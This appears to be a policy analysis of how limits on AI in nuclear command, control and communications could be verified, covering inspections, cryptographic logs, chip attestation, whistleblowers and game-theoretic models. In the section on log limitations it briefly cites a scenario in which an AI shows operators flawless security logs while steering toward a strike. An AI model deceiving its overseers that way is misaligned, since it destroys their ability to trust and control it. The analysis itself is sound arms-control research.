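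In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), a Canadian professor and university AI official, describes how secrecy and demands for inspection can reinforce each other. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions leave the other side uncertain, so opponents of the treaty there demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of espionage. AI makes both sides' worries worse, because a state also has to consider what a rival's future software could infer from data handed over today. Daley writes mainly about a possible agreement between the United States and China on training large AI models, but the reasoning also applies to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

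Science alone cannot settle how much uncertainty is acceptable in verifying a treaty. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers reflected political judgements about risk. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. If negotiators on nuclear command, control and communications followed that example, they would regulate the links that outsiders can observe and leave out the software inside warning centres, which may be more dangerous.

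### How far does the comparison with biological weapons hold?

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a natural comparison because it has no standing system of international verification and bans a technology that is hard to distinguish from permitted work. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector checking what it is used for might also see a company's valuable production methods. Daley notes that negotiations on a verification system failed over commercial secrecy, biodefence research and export controls. The technology was only part of the problem, but it made those disputes harder to settle.

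Limits on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are hard to verify for the same basic reason as the Biological Weapons Convention. The equipment is legal, and only its use may be forbidden. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after joining that convention.

The comparison with biological weapons is imperfect, and some of the differences make AI links look easier to verify. Only nine states have nuclear command systems, and a treaty could name the sites where they receive warnings and send orders, whereas dangerous biological work could take place in thousands of laboratories and factories. States may also have less motive to cheat, because a badly designed AI link could cause a disaster for the state that installed it, while a hidden biological weapon mainly threatens other countries. But that risk will not deter a government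 that believes its link is safe and gives it an advantage.

Other differences make AI links harder to verify. Making a biological weapon requires someone to grow and store an organism, which may leave physical traces that inspectors can sample. Copying a model or changing a setting leaves traces only in computer records that the state controls. The convention also bans biological weapons completely, so finding one proves a violation. A limit on coupling would leave plenty of legal AI in the same buildings, so inspectors who found a model would still have to show that the state was using it in a forbidden way. Inspectors at a warning centre would also be working near secrets that concern national survival, rather than the mostly commercial secrets of a vaccine factory.

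### Reasons for less pessimism

Some obstacles may be smaller than they seem. Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the pace of AI research matters less than how quickly armed forces can absorb it, because officers have to learn each new tool and commanders have to change their plans and routines around it. An agreement made now would therefore cover systems that states will still be learning to use for years. The institute adds that because much AI comes from private companies, some of the standards for testing it are already public, so negotiators could refer to them without revealing secrets.

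Slow adoption gives negotiators more time but does not solve the problem of breakout. A state that had never used a forbidden link might need years to build one and train people to rely on it, while one that had used the link for five years before the treaty could switch it back on with the same officers and procedures. A treaty would therefore be easier to verify if states agreed to it before adopting the links it forbids.

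#### A small and specialised system

The difficulty of verification also depends on whether negotiators try to limit AI in general or only a few uses. Vaynman and Volpe's framework puts AI in general in the dead zone because it has so many uses, but nuclear command is a narrow use. That might move a treaty on AI in NC3 to the second row of their table, alongside civilian nuclear technology, where states have accepted intrusive inspections. A talk by the same two scholars, announced in CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), similarly suggested that studying how AI changes existing weapon platforms may be more productive than trying to govern AI models as a whole.

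States accepted inspections of civilian reactors and enrichment plants because these sites reveal little about their armed forces. Inspecting a command centre, by contrast, could reveal how the state plans to survive a nuclear attack. If the centre also serves conventional forces, as entangled systems do, an inspector could learn about those too. There may also be many systems to inspect, since the US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. A treaty that covered only the few computers between warning and launch would be easier to inspect, but it would miss errors that reach those computers from other systems.

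#### Traces of training and testing

Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out that bystanders cannot see AI in use, but that it has to be joined to hardware or infrastructure to have a military effect. Contractors have to do that work, and a sensible commander would want to test the new link and train officers to use it before relying on it in a crisis. Spies or satellites might detect some of this activity even if they never saw the software.

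Daley expects training runs for the largest AI models to remain fairly visible for now, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. But a program that sorts infrared signals could be far smaller, and a state could train it on computers that also do ordinary work. Monitoring large data centres would therefore do little to show whether a warning centre was running such a program.

Traces are also easier to find in some countries than in others. The Pentagon publicly announces some of its AI projects, and reporters and members of Congress ask about them. China and Russia disclose much less. Coe and Vaynman found a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage. It therefore pushed for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted.

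A stronger reply is that a state may gain little by cheating. Restoring an AI link might save a few minutes in a crisis, which is much less than a state would gain from a hidden stock of nuclear weapons. If governments agreed that the advantage was small, they could accept weaker monitoring. In the table of invented values above, cutting the gain from cheating from 50 to 20 reduced the necessary detection rate from 88% to 13%. But some American commanders have described superiority in military AI as a possibly decisive advantage, and a government that believed them would want to be almost certain that its rival was not cheating.

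### Why states wait

If a limit is easier to verify before states adopt the technology, governments have a reason to negotiate early, but they usually do not. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019), a working paper revised in May 2026, suggests that secrecy is the reason. A state that leads in a technology hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, and the rivals hide theirs. The leader therefore cannot tell how quickly the others are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually close to deployment or already in use, and the leader is in a competition it cannot win.

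In Canfil's model, an early limit appeals only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will not last. The evidence includes a data set of anticipatory agreements since 1850 and case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. Perry World House cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* when discussing a related obstacle, that states want to stay flexible while still adopting a technology.

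Secrecy therefore discourages states from negotiating while a limit would be easiest to verify, and later it keeps inspectors out. Some government statements about AI in NC3 fit this pattern. Russia called the General Assembly's resolution premature, and India said that AI might still improve these systems. But neither government mentioned uncertainty about its rivals' progress, so their statements are weak evidence for Canfil's particular explanation.

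States have sometimes banned a technology in advance even though they could not verify the ban. In an earlier version of the argument, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil found that this can happen when leaders doubt the technology would be useful. Governments seem to have such doubts about letting software launch nuclear weapons. They have far fewer about using it to speed up warning and advice, so they are less likely to give up those uses without a reliable way to check on rivals.

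## Which verification methods could work, and how far does each reach?

Inspectors can check a cable much more easily than a computer program, because they can see whether it joins two machines without learning how either machine works. Limits on AI in nuclear command would therefore be easiest to verify if they covered the connections that carry data into and out of secret systems, and hardest if they covered what the software inside does. Every method misses some kinds of cheating, so a treaty would need several methods that miss different kinds.

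### Declaring systems and links

Most inspection systems start with a list, and here each state would list the sites that receive nuclear warnings or send nuclear orders, the AI systems linked to them, and the points where data cross between networks. For each link, it would state what data pass, in which direction, and who must approve any resulting action.

States already make similar declarations about physical facilities. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses what each of the agency's methods could offer for AI.

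A declaration makes cheating easier to prove, though it does not prove that a state is complying. If the treaty forbids every link missing from the list, inspectors who find an unlisted cable need not show what the state used it for. The United States had the same advantage in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, because the radar's location alone broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Early lists would probably contain honest mistakes because they would have to cover so many systems. A penalty-free correction period would help inspectors tell these mistakes from concealment.

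States could draw up such lists now, but they would hesitate to hand them over because a complete list of links would also help an enemy choose targets.

### Inspecting the points where networks meet

If a treaty banned any connection between two machines, inspectors would look for cables, radios and unused sockets. If it allowed data to flow in one direction only, they would look for a data diode, which has a light source on one side and a light detector on the other, so nothing can travel back. Nuclear power plants and classified networks already use data diodes. An inspector can test one by trying to send a signal the wrong way, without reading any of the real data.

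A one-way link blocks faults in only one direction. A diode that lets a nuclear command centre send status reports to a conventional headquarters will stop faults in the conventional network from travelling back, but one that runs from a warning computer to a launch system will carry a false alarm as well as an ordinary cable would. Only a gap with a person in it would serve as a firebreak between warning and launch.

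Even an air gap can be crossed. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) cites Stuxnet, malicious software that reached Iran's uranium centrifuges although no network connected them to the outside world. People can carry software or data across a gap on a portable drive. An inspector who finds no cable has therefore shown that there is no permanent connection at that spot, but not that AI output never crosses the gap.

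The hosts could cover everything in the room except the sockets and cables. The inspectors would still learn where the connection is and roughly how many lines it has, which is information useful to an attacker. A state might therefore accept visits to only some of its connection points.

#### How many points must inspectors visit?

Suppose a state declares 40 connection points and secretly breaks the rules at two of them. If inspectors choose 10 points at random, they will miss both violations only if both are among the 30 points they skip:

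chance of missing both = (30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 56%

They therefore have a 44% chance of finding at least one violation. To raise that to 90%, they need to inspect 27 points, which reduces the chance of missing every violation to (13/40) × (12/39) = 10%.

These figures hold if inspectors recognise every violation they see. The last column of the table gives the figures if they recognise only half.

| Points inspected, out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one, if inspectors recognise every violation | Chance if they recognise half |
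|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 24% |
| 20 | 76% | 44% |
| 27 | 90% | 56% |
| 40 | 100% | 75% |

Good access therefore matters more than many visits. Inspectors who can recognise every violation achieve in 10 visits what inspectors who recognise only half of them achieve in 20.

A 44% chance of detection may be enough to deter a state that would gain little by cheating. If inspectors returned each year and made a new selection of 10 points, and the two violations stayed in place, they would have a 90% chance of finding at least one within four years.

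Sampling covers only the links that a state declares. If the two violations are on cables that the state left off its list, inspecting all 40 declared points will find neither. A government that plans to cheat therefore has an obvious reason to use undeclared cables. Sampling still has some value, because it pushes cheating away from equipment that the state already has and onto separate lines that someone must install, maintain and keep secret.

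Operators could also unplug a forbidden cable before a visit. Seals on unused sockets would make this harder, because plugging in a cable would break the seal. Cameras would help too, and the IAEA has long used both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest cameras to stop operators from secretly moving AI chips out of declared data centres. They note that most technical tools for verifying AI agreements need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them. The equipment for inspecting connection points is ready, but getting states to let inspectors in is difficult.

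### A log of human authorisations

A log could provide evidence that a person approved what crossed a connection, which looking at the connection doesn't reveal. The best-known scheme is in Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They thought it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, so they proposed verifying a ban on autonomous weapons by checking afterwards that a person had ordered each attack.

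Their scheme depends on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. With a good hashing method, nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash or make a second file with the same hash.

Suppose the scheme is adapted to nuclear command, and at 02:10 a warning model recommends raising the alert level of a bomber force. The treaty requires a person to authorise the change.

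1. **Record.** The officer's console saves the model's recommendation, what the officer saw, which other source they checked, their decision and the times. Gubrud and Altmann would also film the operator's hands on the controls and record codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. **Fingerprint.** A recorder calculates the fingerprint of this file and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because both sides know exactly how its hardware and software work.
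3. **Publication.** The state keeps the file and gives the fingerprint to the treaty's inspectorate. In the 2013 proposal, inspectors collect the fingerprints during regular visits. Someone who stole them would learn nothing about the contents of the files.
4. **Challenge.** Months later, another state asks why the bombers dispersed that night. The inspectorate asks for the entry that covers it.
5. **Opening.** The state hands over the file, perhaps with some parts hidden. Inspectors calculate its fingerprint again and compare it with the one they already hold.

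If the file's fingerprint matches the published one, the file is the same one the state had when it published the fingerprint, so the state cannot have altered it after the challenge.

Standard cryptography would fix some weaknesses in this outline. If a file contained only a time and the word "approved" or "refused", a rival could calculate the fingerprint of every possible file and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each file prevents this. Including the previous entry's fingerprint in each new entry links them in a chain, so nobody can remove an entry from the middle without breaking the chain.

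A sudden increase in the number of fingerprints could also reveal a crisis. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest sending them in daily or weekly bundles. A computer can combine fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one remains. A state could publish one such fingerprint each day for 1,024 slots, most filled with random data. To open a single slot, it would reveal that slot's contents and ten intermediate fingerprints, and inspectors would learn nothing about the other 1,023.

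#### What a matching fingerprint cannot prove

The scheme proves that nobody altered the record, but not that the record is complete. Suppose a state raises its alert level 12 times in a year. An officer approves 11 of the changes, and software makes the twelfth by itself through a connection that bypasses the console. The log contains 11 entries, every fingerprint matches and the chain is unbroken, so inspectors could open all 11 without finding anything wrong.

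A second recorder at the receiving end would help. Gubrud and Altmann proposed putting one on each weapon to check that a human command came before the shot. In the example, a recorder on the system that changes the alert level would count 12 changes, which inspectors could compare with the 11 approvals. But neither recorder would register a change that reached the bombers by another route.

The contents might also be false when they are recorded. A state could stage an approval by having someone press the button after software had already decided. Harack and colleagues mention doubts about whether the stored data would be the real operational data. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI in nuclear command that shows its operators flawless logs of security checks while its reasoning leads toward a strike. A fingerprint would protect such a log from tampering but wouldn't make it accurate.

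But opened entries could provide evidence about whether approval had become a formality. An officer who approved 50 recommendations in a row, each within three seconds, probably did not check any of them. The state would be reluctant to reveal those response times, because an attacker could use them to plan an attack.

The scheme also suits drones better than nuclear warning because people on the ground see a drone strike, so they know which record to ask for. In nuclear warning, outsiders can see bombers disperse but not a model discarding a satellite signal. To check for such hidden events, the inspectorate could open entries at random, as Harack and colleagues propose for AI work in data centres. It would choose the entries after the state had published their fingerprints, so the state could not prepare only those entries. Waiting a year or two before asking to see them would make the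 contents less useful to an attacker, but it would also delay the discovery of cheating.

Gubrud and Altmann considered their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic targets, but they expected that issues of "strategic concern" might need stronger ones and did not claim that logs would be enough in a case like this. Harack and colleagues say that logging requires some changes to how data move but no speculative technology. In their view, its success depends on whether inspectors can judge the records without exposing military secrets, which is still an unsolved problem.

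Fingerprints could also make declarations safer. A state with 40 connection points could list them all and publish only a combined fingerprint of the list. Inspectors would then choose ten entries at random for the state to reveal. The state could not change the list after the draw, and the other 30 locations would stay secret.

### Hardware that attests to its software

Some processors can report which software they are running, a feature called remote attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When the machine starts, it takes a fingerprint of each program before running it, and the chip signs the list of fingerprints with its key. An inspector compares the list with the fingerprints of the versions both sides have agreed to allow.

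This could help with the satellite filter described earlier, which a state may use to label signals but not to discard them. If the fingerprint covers the filter's settings as well as its model, switching from labelling to discarding will change the fingerprint. Inspectors would notice the change without learning how faint a signal must be for the filter to ignore it.

Someone would still have to check that the approved version obeys the rules. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. It would run agreed tests on a state's software and release only the results, so that neither side could copy the software or the other's tests. States would have to trust the centre with some of their most sensitive programs. Even then, inspectors could confirm only which model a state uses and how that model performed on the tests, not how it would behave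 in a crisis.

Attestation also covers only the machines that have it. It would not detect an ordinary computer on the next desk, and it doesn't show where a program's output goes. Software updates would cause constant friction because each new version has a new fingerprint, and a state that found a dangerous security flaw would not want to wait for a rival's permission to fix it.

The greatest difficulty is trusting the hardware. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip after production without destroying it. They also note that when the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear weapons, Pakistan feared that the technology might let Washington block the weapons' use. A government would have the same fear about a foreign-approved chip in its warning centre.

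Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. That might be acceptable in a commercial data centre. But in nuclear command, a rival that could make the outputs disagree could switch off part of the system during a crisis. Hardware used there would therefore have to report violations without being able to stop the machine.

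Aarne and Petrie would also protect the supply of these devices by thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000. If a manufacturer tampered with 1,000 devices, this testing would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But a state might need only ten altered devices to cheat in a warning centre, and the chance of catching one of those is about 1%.

Leading AI chips already offer a commercial form of attestation, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded government. Aarne and Petrie call the use of their own design in military systems "quite speculative". They haven't worked out how to stop a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins. They say a state could also stop reporting at any time, but an agreement might last if both sides wanted verification and each could stop reporting if the other did.

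### What carries over from civilian data centres

Nearly all recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the large data centres that train and run advanced models. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on training and running these models today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same effort. A nuclear warning centre stays in one place, like a data centre, but its secrets are at least as sensitive as a weapon's.

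Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that tap network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If one layer failed, another might still catch the violation. But they designed the system for operations that use thousands of high-end chips for months, whereas a program that sorts infrared signals might run on a single machine.

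This difference in scale rules out some of the tools. Power sensors can reveal a large hidden training run, but a small program would fall within their margin of error. Scher and Thiergart favour a cap on the data flowing in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to take part in a large training run elsewhere. Such a cap would not help with a firebreak, because a command to raise an alert level needs only a few bytes.

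Secrecy rules out some other methods. Baker and colleagues point out that network taps work only if the inspectors can read the traffic or the operator shares the decryption key. No nuclear-armed state would share the keys to its nuclear communications. A simpler tap could count messages or confirm that they flow in one direction, which would be enough to verify some rules about links between systems.

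| Tool designed for data centres | How mature it is | Use on a classified military network |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and filming them | Ready | Little, since a warning program needs few chips |
| Attestation by chips | On sale, but doubtful against a determined state | Possible for a few declared machines |
| Network taps | Early prototypes | Counting messages or checking their direction, but not reading them |
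| Power and other physical sensors | Research | Almost none |
| Caps on data flow | Feasible with small changes to existing equipment | None for short commands |
| Repeating declared work on trusted computers | Early prototypes | Possible for old log entries, in a neutral data centre |
| Protected reporting and interviews | Ready | Some, though few people may know of a violation |

Engineers have begun to build some of these tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware company's pilot system, which combines network taps with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site at Lucid Computing, a start-up, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the results, including failures. These are the developers' accounts of unfinished work on civilian equipment,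 and they do not show that any of the tools would withstand a military intelligence agency's attempts to defeat it.

Governments would also want proof that a tool collects only what the treaty allows. Daley calls this "filterability" and says the inspected state should be able to check what the tool collected, what the inspectors kept and what they passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six limited verification tasks, which is still far from a complete system facing a hostile state. He also recommends joint testing before any treaty exists. An international group of scientists set a precedent by spending two decades developing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban's verification system.

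The most useful result of this research for warning centres may be the method of publishing a record's fingerprint first and opening the record later. This works as well for one machine as for 10,000, and the record can stay secret until a challenge. Harack and colleagues think that with enough work, armed forces could even use such methods to prove compliance without revealing where their computers are.

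### Staff, exercises and intelligence

None of the methods so far would reliably find a link that a state has hidden, but people who work with it might report it. Under a protected reporting scheme, staff could tell inspectors about a violation without being punished. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings, anonymous reports and financial rewards, along with strict limits on what staff may disclose. In a warning centre, inspectors might be allowed to ask only whether any link is missing from the declaration, which staff could answer without describing how anything works.

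Whistleblower schemes need little technology, so states could introduce them quickly. They work better when more people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, but a handful of technicians could connect an AI program to a warning system. Those technicians would have passed strict security checks and might agree with the decision to connect it. They would also doubt promises of protection. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, spent 18 years in prison after revealing details of the site's weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986.

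Interviews can catch people who don't intend to reveal anything, because a group will struggle to tell the same false story in detail. But a state could prepare a small group well, and would insist on having an official in the room. Reporting schemes and interviews would both work better in countries where people can safely criticise their government, so a treaty that relied on them would be lopsided.

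Observers could also attend exercises. The host would feed a false warning into a training system, and foreign officers would watch whether a person had to approve each step, how long the decision took and whether anyone consulted an independent source. This would be one of the few ways to check a rule about decision time. European states have invited foreign observers to large conventional exercises for decades, but nuclear warning exercises are far more secret, and observers would learn how their rival would respond to an attack.

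A good performance would prove only that the state can follow the rule. The state could still keep a faster procedure for wartime, just as it can give an untargeted missile a target within minutes. Officers may also behave differently in a real crisis. In a table-top exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran for a study sponsored by the US State Department, players trusted human advisers more than AI tools. Many experts fear the opposite, that people will trust AI too much, and the exercise's result may not hold for officers who have used a reliable system daily for years.

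National intelligence is the only method here that needs no cooperation from the inspected state. Satellites and spies may detect some of the work that goes into a new link. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect intelligence to reveal any forbidden activity large enough to pose a serious strategic threat. That is reasonable for a fleet of autonomous weapons, which needs factories and field tests, but a forbidden link in a warning centre could be strategically important and still small enough for intelligence to miss.

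Intelligence gathering would also conflict with the proposed ban on cyber operations against nuclear command. Many arms control treaties forbid interfering with the satellites and sensors the other side uses to check compliance. Secretly breaking into a rival's network might be the most informative way to check its software, but the ban would prohibit it. Negotiators could try to allow spying and forbid disruption, though the victim of an intrusion often cannot tell which it is. It would be safer to give up such intrusions and accept less certainty about the software.

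### Which rules could states check?

The table matches these methods to the types of rule that researchers and campaigners have proposed. The last column is a rough judgement of how well states could verify each rule if they accepted the methods listed.

| Rule | Most useful methods | What could escape them | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated launch decision | Inspection of the connections to the launch system, and logs at both ends | A second, hidden route to the launch system | Fair |
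| No AI in named functions | Declarations, attestation and reports by staff | A small undeclared program | Poor |
| Firebreaks | Declarations, random inspections, seals and logs | An undeclared cable, or data carried across by hand | Best |
| One warning channel without AI | Attestation of that channel's software, and inspection of its links | AI output that arrives as ordinary data | Fair |
| Minimum decision time | Observed exercises, and the times in opened log entries | A faster procedure kept for wartime | Poor |
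| No interference with another state's nuclear command | The victim's own monitoring, and intelligence | An intruder who waits, or whom nobody can identify | Poor |

The AI-free warning channel is easier to verify than a wider ban on AI because inspectors would have less to examine. An older radar program that follows fixed rules may be short enough for experts to read in full, and it should rarely need updating. The state would still have to let someone read it, perhaps in a neutral data centre.

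The most verifiable arrangement is a physical gap between the systems that warn of an attack and those that send launch orders, with a person carrying information across it. Each state would declare every connection to either set of systems and seal the unused sockets. Inspectors would check a random selection of these connections and sockets at short notice, and recorders on both sides of the gap would publish a digital fingerprint of each authorisation. States would rely mainly on protected whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies to detect undeclared links.

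Inspectors could begin with the declarations, seals and visits, which need no new technology, and add the logs once both sides had tested the recorders. They would not need to examine an AI model, so they would not learn whether the warning was accurate, whether two warning channels shared a flaw, or whether the officer at the gap had good reason to believe what was on the screen.

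## What can states do without verification?

Inspectors could check for a physical gap between warning and launch systems, but no nuclear-armed state has agreed to such inspections. Without them, the most reliable limits are those a state would keep even if it knew its rival had not kept them.

### A limit that needs no inspector

A government that couples AI tightly to its forces can act faster, but it also risks an accident that its officers cannot stop in time. If it fears the accident more than it values the speed, it has reason to keep the coupling loose whatever its rival does. A small game shows when this holds. Two states each choose loose or tight coupling, and four numbers determine how well each does:

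- c is what a state expects to lose from accidents in its own tightly coupled systems.
- e is what it expects to lose from accidents in its rival's.
- a is what it gains by being faster than its rival.
- d is what it loses by being slower.

If both states choose the same coupling, neither is faster, so a and d drop out of the payoffs. The first table uses invented values: c and e are 4, and a and d are 1. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

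| | B couples loosely | B couples tightly |
|---|---|---|
| A couples loosely | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
| A couples tightly | −3, −5 | −8, −8 |

A does better with loose coupling whether B is loose (0 against −3) or tight (−5 against −8). The same is true for B, so both stay loose and neither needs to inspect the other. This happens whenever c is larger than both a and d. The value of e doesn't affect this result, because a state suffers from its rival's accidents whatever it does itself.

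Letting software launch nuclear weapons probably fits this table for most states, since it offers little and could go disastrously wrong. The exception is a state that expects to lose its leaders or its communications early in a war. Wehsener and colleagues describe an "always/never" dilemma, in which nuclear weapons must always work when leaders order their use and never work otherwise. They quote the scholars Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda as saying that a state preoccupied with "always" may build a system that tends to "fail-deadly". For such a state, d is large, and fear of accidents may not keep AI out of launch decisions.

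### How speed breaks the result

In a conventional war, the side that finds and hits targets first may destroy much of the other's force. Suppose this advantage raises a and d from 1 to 6, while accidents do as much harm as before.

| | B couples loosely | B couples tightly |
|---|---|---|
| A couples loosely | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| A couples tightly | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

Now each state does better with tight coupling whatever the other does. Both end up with −8, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by staying loose. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an unverified promise does not solve it, because each state still gains by breaking the promise.

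Nuclear and conventional forces share satellites and networks, so a government that is cautious about nuclear weapons may still bring fast AI close to them by using it in conventional forces. A firebreak between the two kinds of forces would help keep decisions about them separate. The state could then pursue speed in its conventional forces while staying cautious in nuclear command.

There is also a case in between. A state that has no wish to start a war may gain little from being faster but lose a lot from being slower. With a at 2 and d at 6, its best choice depends on its rival:

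| | B couples loosely | B couples tightly |
|---|---|---|
| A couples loosely | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| A couples tightly | −2, −10 | −8, −8 |

If q is the probability that the rival has coupled tightly, loose coupling is worth −10q on average and tight coupling is worth −2 − 6q. Loose coupling is better when q is below 50%. Reassurance can therefore change a rival's decision. If a state lowers its rival's estimate of the chance that it has coupled tightly from 60% to 40%, the rival's better option switches from tight to loose coupling.

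Scenarios in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) follow similar reasoning. The institute wrote them to prompt discussion at an April 2025 workshop in Washington for more than 60 officials, technical experts and others. In one, states keep AI out of critical nuclear functions partly because they do not trust it, but less cautious rivals begin to outpace them. In another, the United States and China hold back while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not, and the cautious states must either accept the risk or copy their rivals. The scenarios are not evidence that any state will behave this way.

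The game also assumes that governments know how likely an accident is. If officials underestimate c, they may couple AI tightly with military systems when caution would serve them better. And if AI becomes more reliable, c itself will fall, and a limit that was self-enforcing may no longer be.

### Looking for one's own mistakes

A fail-safe review is a state's own search for ways its nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. In March 2020, former US senator Sam Nunn proposed that every nuclear-armed state conduct one, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. In December 2021, Congress required an independent American review, which was finished in 2024.

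The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* stresses that a review needs no negotiation. Its examples of safeguards include coded locks on weapons, switches that prevent detonation even if other safety steps fail, and the rule that no one person can launch a weapon. These all control access to the weapon and would not stop a false warning from persuading a leader to order a launch.

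Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants reviews to cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Williams warns that all three assumptions may no longer hold. She also says few people could do the work, because AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

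Gryazin, writing for the European Leadership Network, suggests that such a review should examine whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether responsibility is clearly assigned, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. For the satellite filter described earlier, reviewers might identify every office that receives its output, feed corrupted data to a separate copy of the filter to see whether officers notice, and check whether the backup runs the same model. They would have to repeat this work after major updates.

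A state can do all this without telling its rivals anything, but its government can also ignore the findings. Kimball calls for independent audits of AI in nuclear operations, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends a standard American method for assessing the risks. Either would make it harder for an office to approve its own project, but both still depend on someone with the authority to stop the project.

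There is interest outside the United States, but it is mostly unofficial. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, the two regional networks have held workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom, but these workshops do not commit any government to a review.

### Sharing ways to test AI

States could also exchange methods for testing AI, such as how to measure false alarms or how to check a model against deliberately corrupted data. Each has a selfish reason to do so, since a rival's unreliable warning system could start a war that destroys both.

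Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' study saw advantages in helping an adversary test its systems, but worried that sharing too much would help it build better ones. Technical participants thought states could agree on standards without revealing sensitive methods. For example, two governments could both require warning models to be tested on 3,000 cases, while keeping the cases and results secret.

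Sharing tests could also leave states worse off by making tight coupling more attractive. In the first table, states kept coupling loose because they feared accidents. If shared tests cut c and e from 4 to 0.5, below the speed advantage of 1, both states would switch to tight coupling and each would get −1 instead of 0. In the second table, they were already coupling tightly, so the same reduction would raise their payoffs from −8 to −1. Sharing tests therefore makes most sense for uses that states will adopt anyway, such as conventional sensors, and least for uses that they avoid because they distrust the technology.

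The United States and China have begun to discuss such exchanges. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before a meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share testing methods in a new dialogue. Bessent was talking about advanced AI models in general, so the exchange might never cover military warning systems.

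### Incident notices and hotlines

A state can send an incident notice to tell a rival that something unusual on its own side was a fault and not a threat. If software mistakenly put bombers on alert, a prompt message could explain the activity before the rival's forces reacted. The 1971 accidents agreement already requires some notices between Washington and Moscow, but it does not mention AI.

A recent case shows how hard it may be to decide what counts as an incident. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a CNN report, American special operations analysts used an AI chatbot in spring 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN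 had four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

Nobody boarded the ship, so under a narrow definition there was no incident to report. Under a broader definition, American officials would have had to tell China that they had nearly seized one of its ships because of a software error, and they would have had an obvious reason to stay silent.

Eight days after CNN's report, the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents. Huxiu infers a connection from the dates, but neither government has confirmed one. Huxiu also says the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

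A hotline is useful even when the state at fault has not noticed a problem, because the other side can ask about it. On 10 May 2025, hours after India struck Pakistan, fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread online. The Irregular Warfare Center says it spread faster than any intelligence service could verify it. An Indian officer with a direct line to a Pakistani counterpart could have asked whether the alert was real. The answer might have been a lie, so the officer would still have needed to check it against satellite and radar data.

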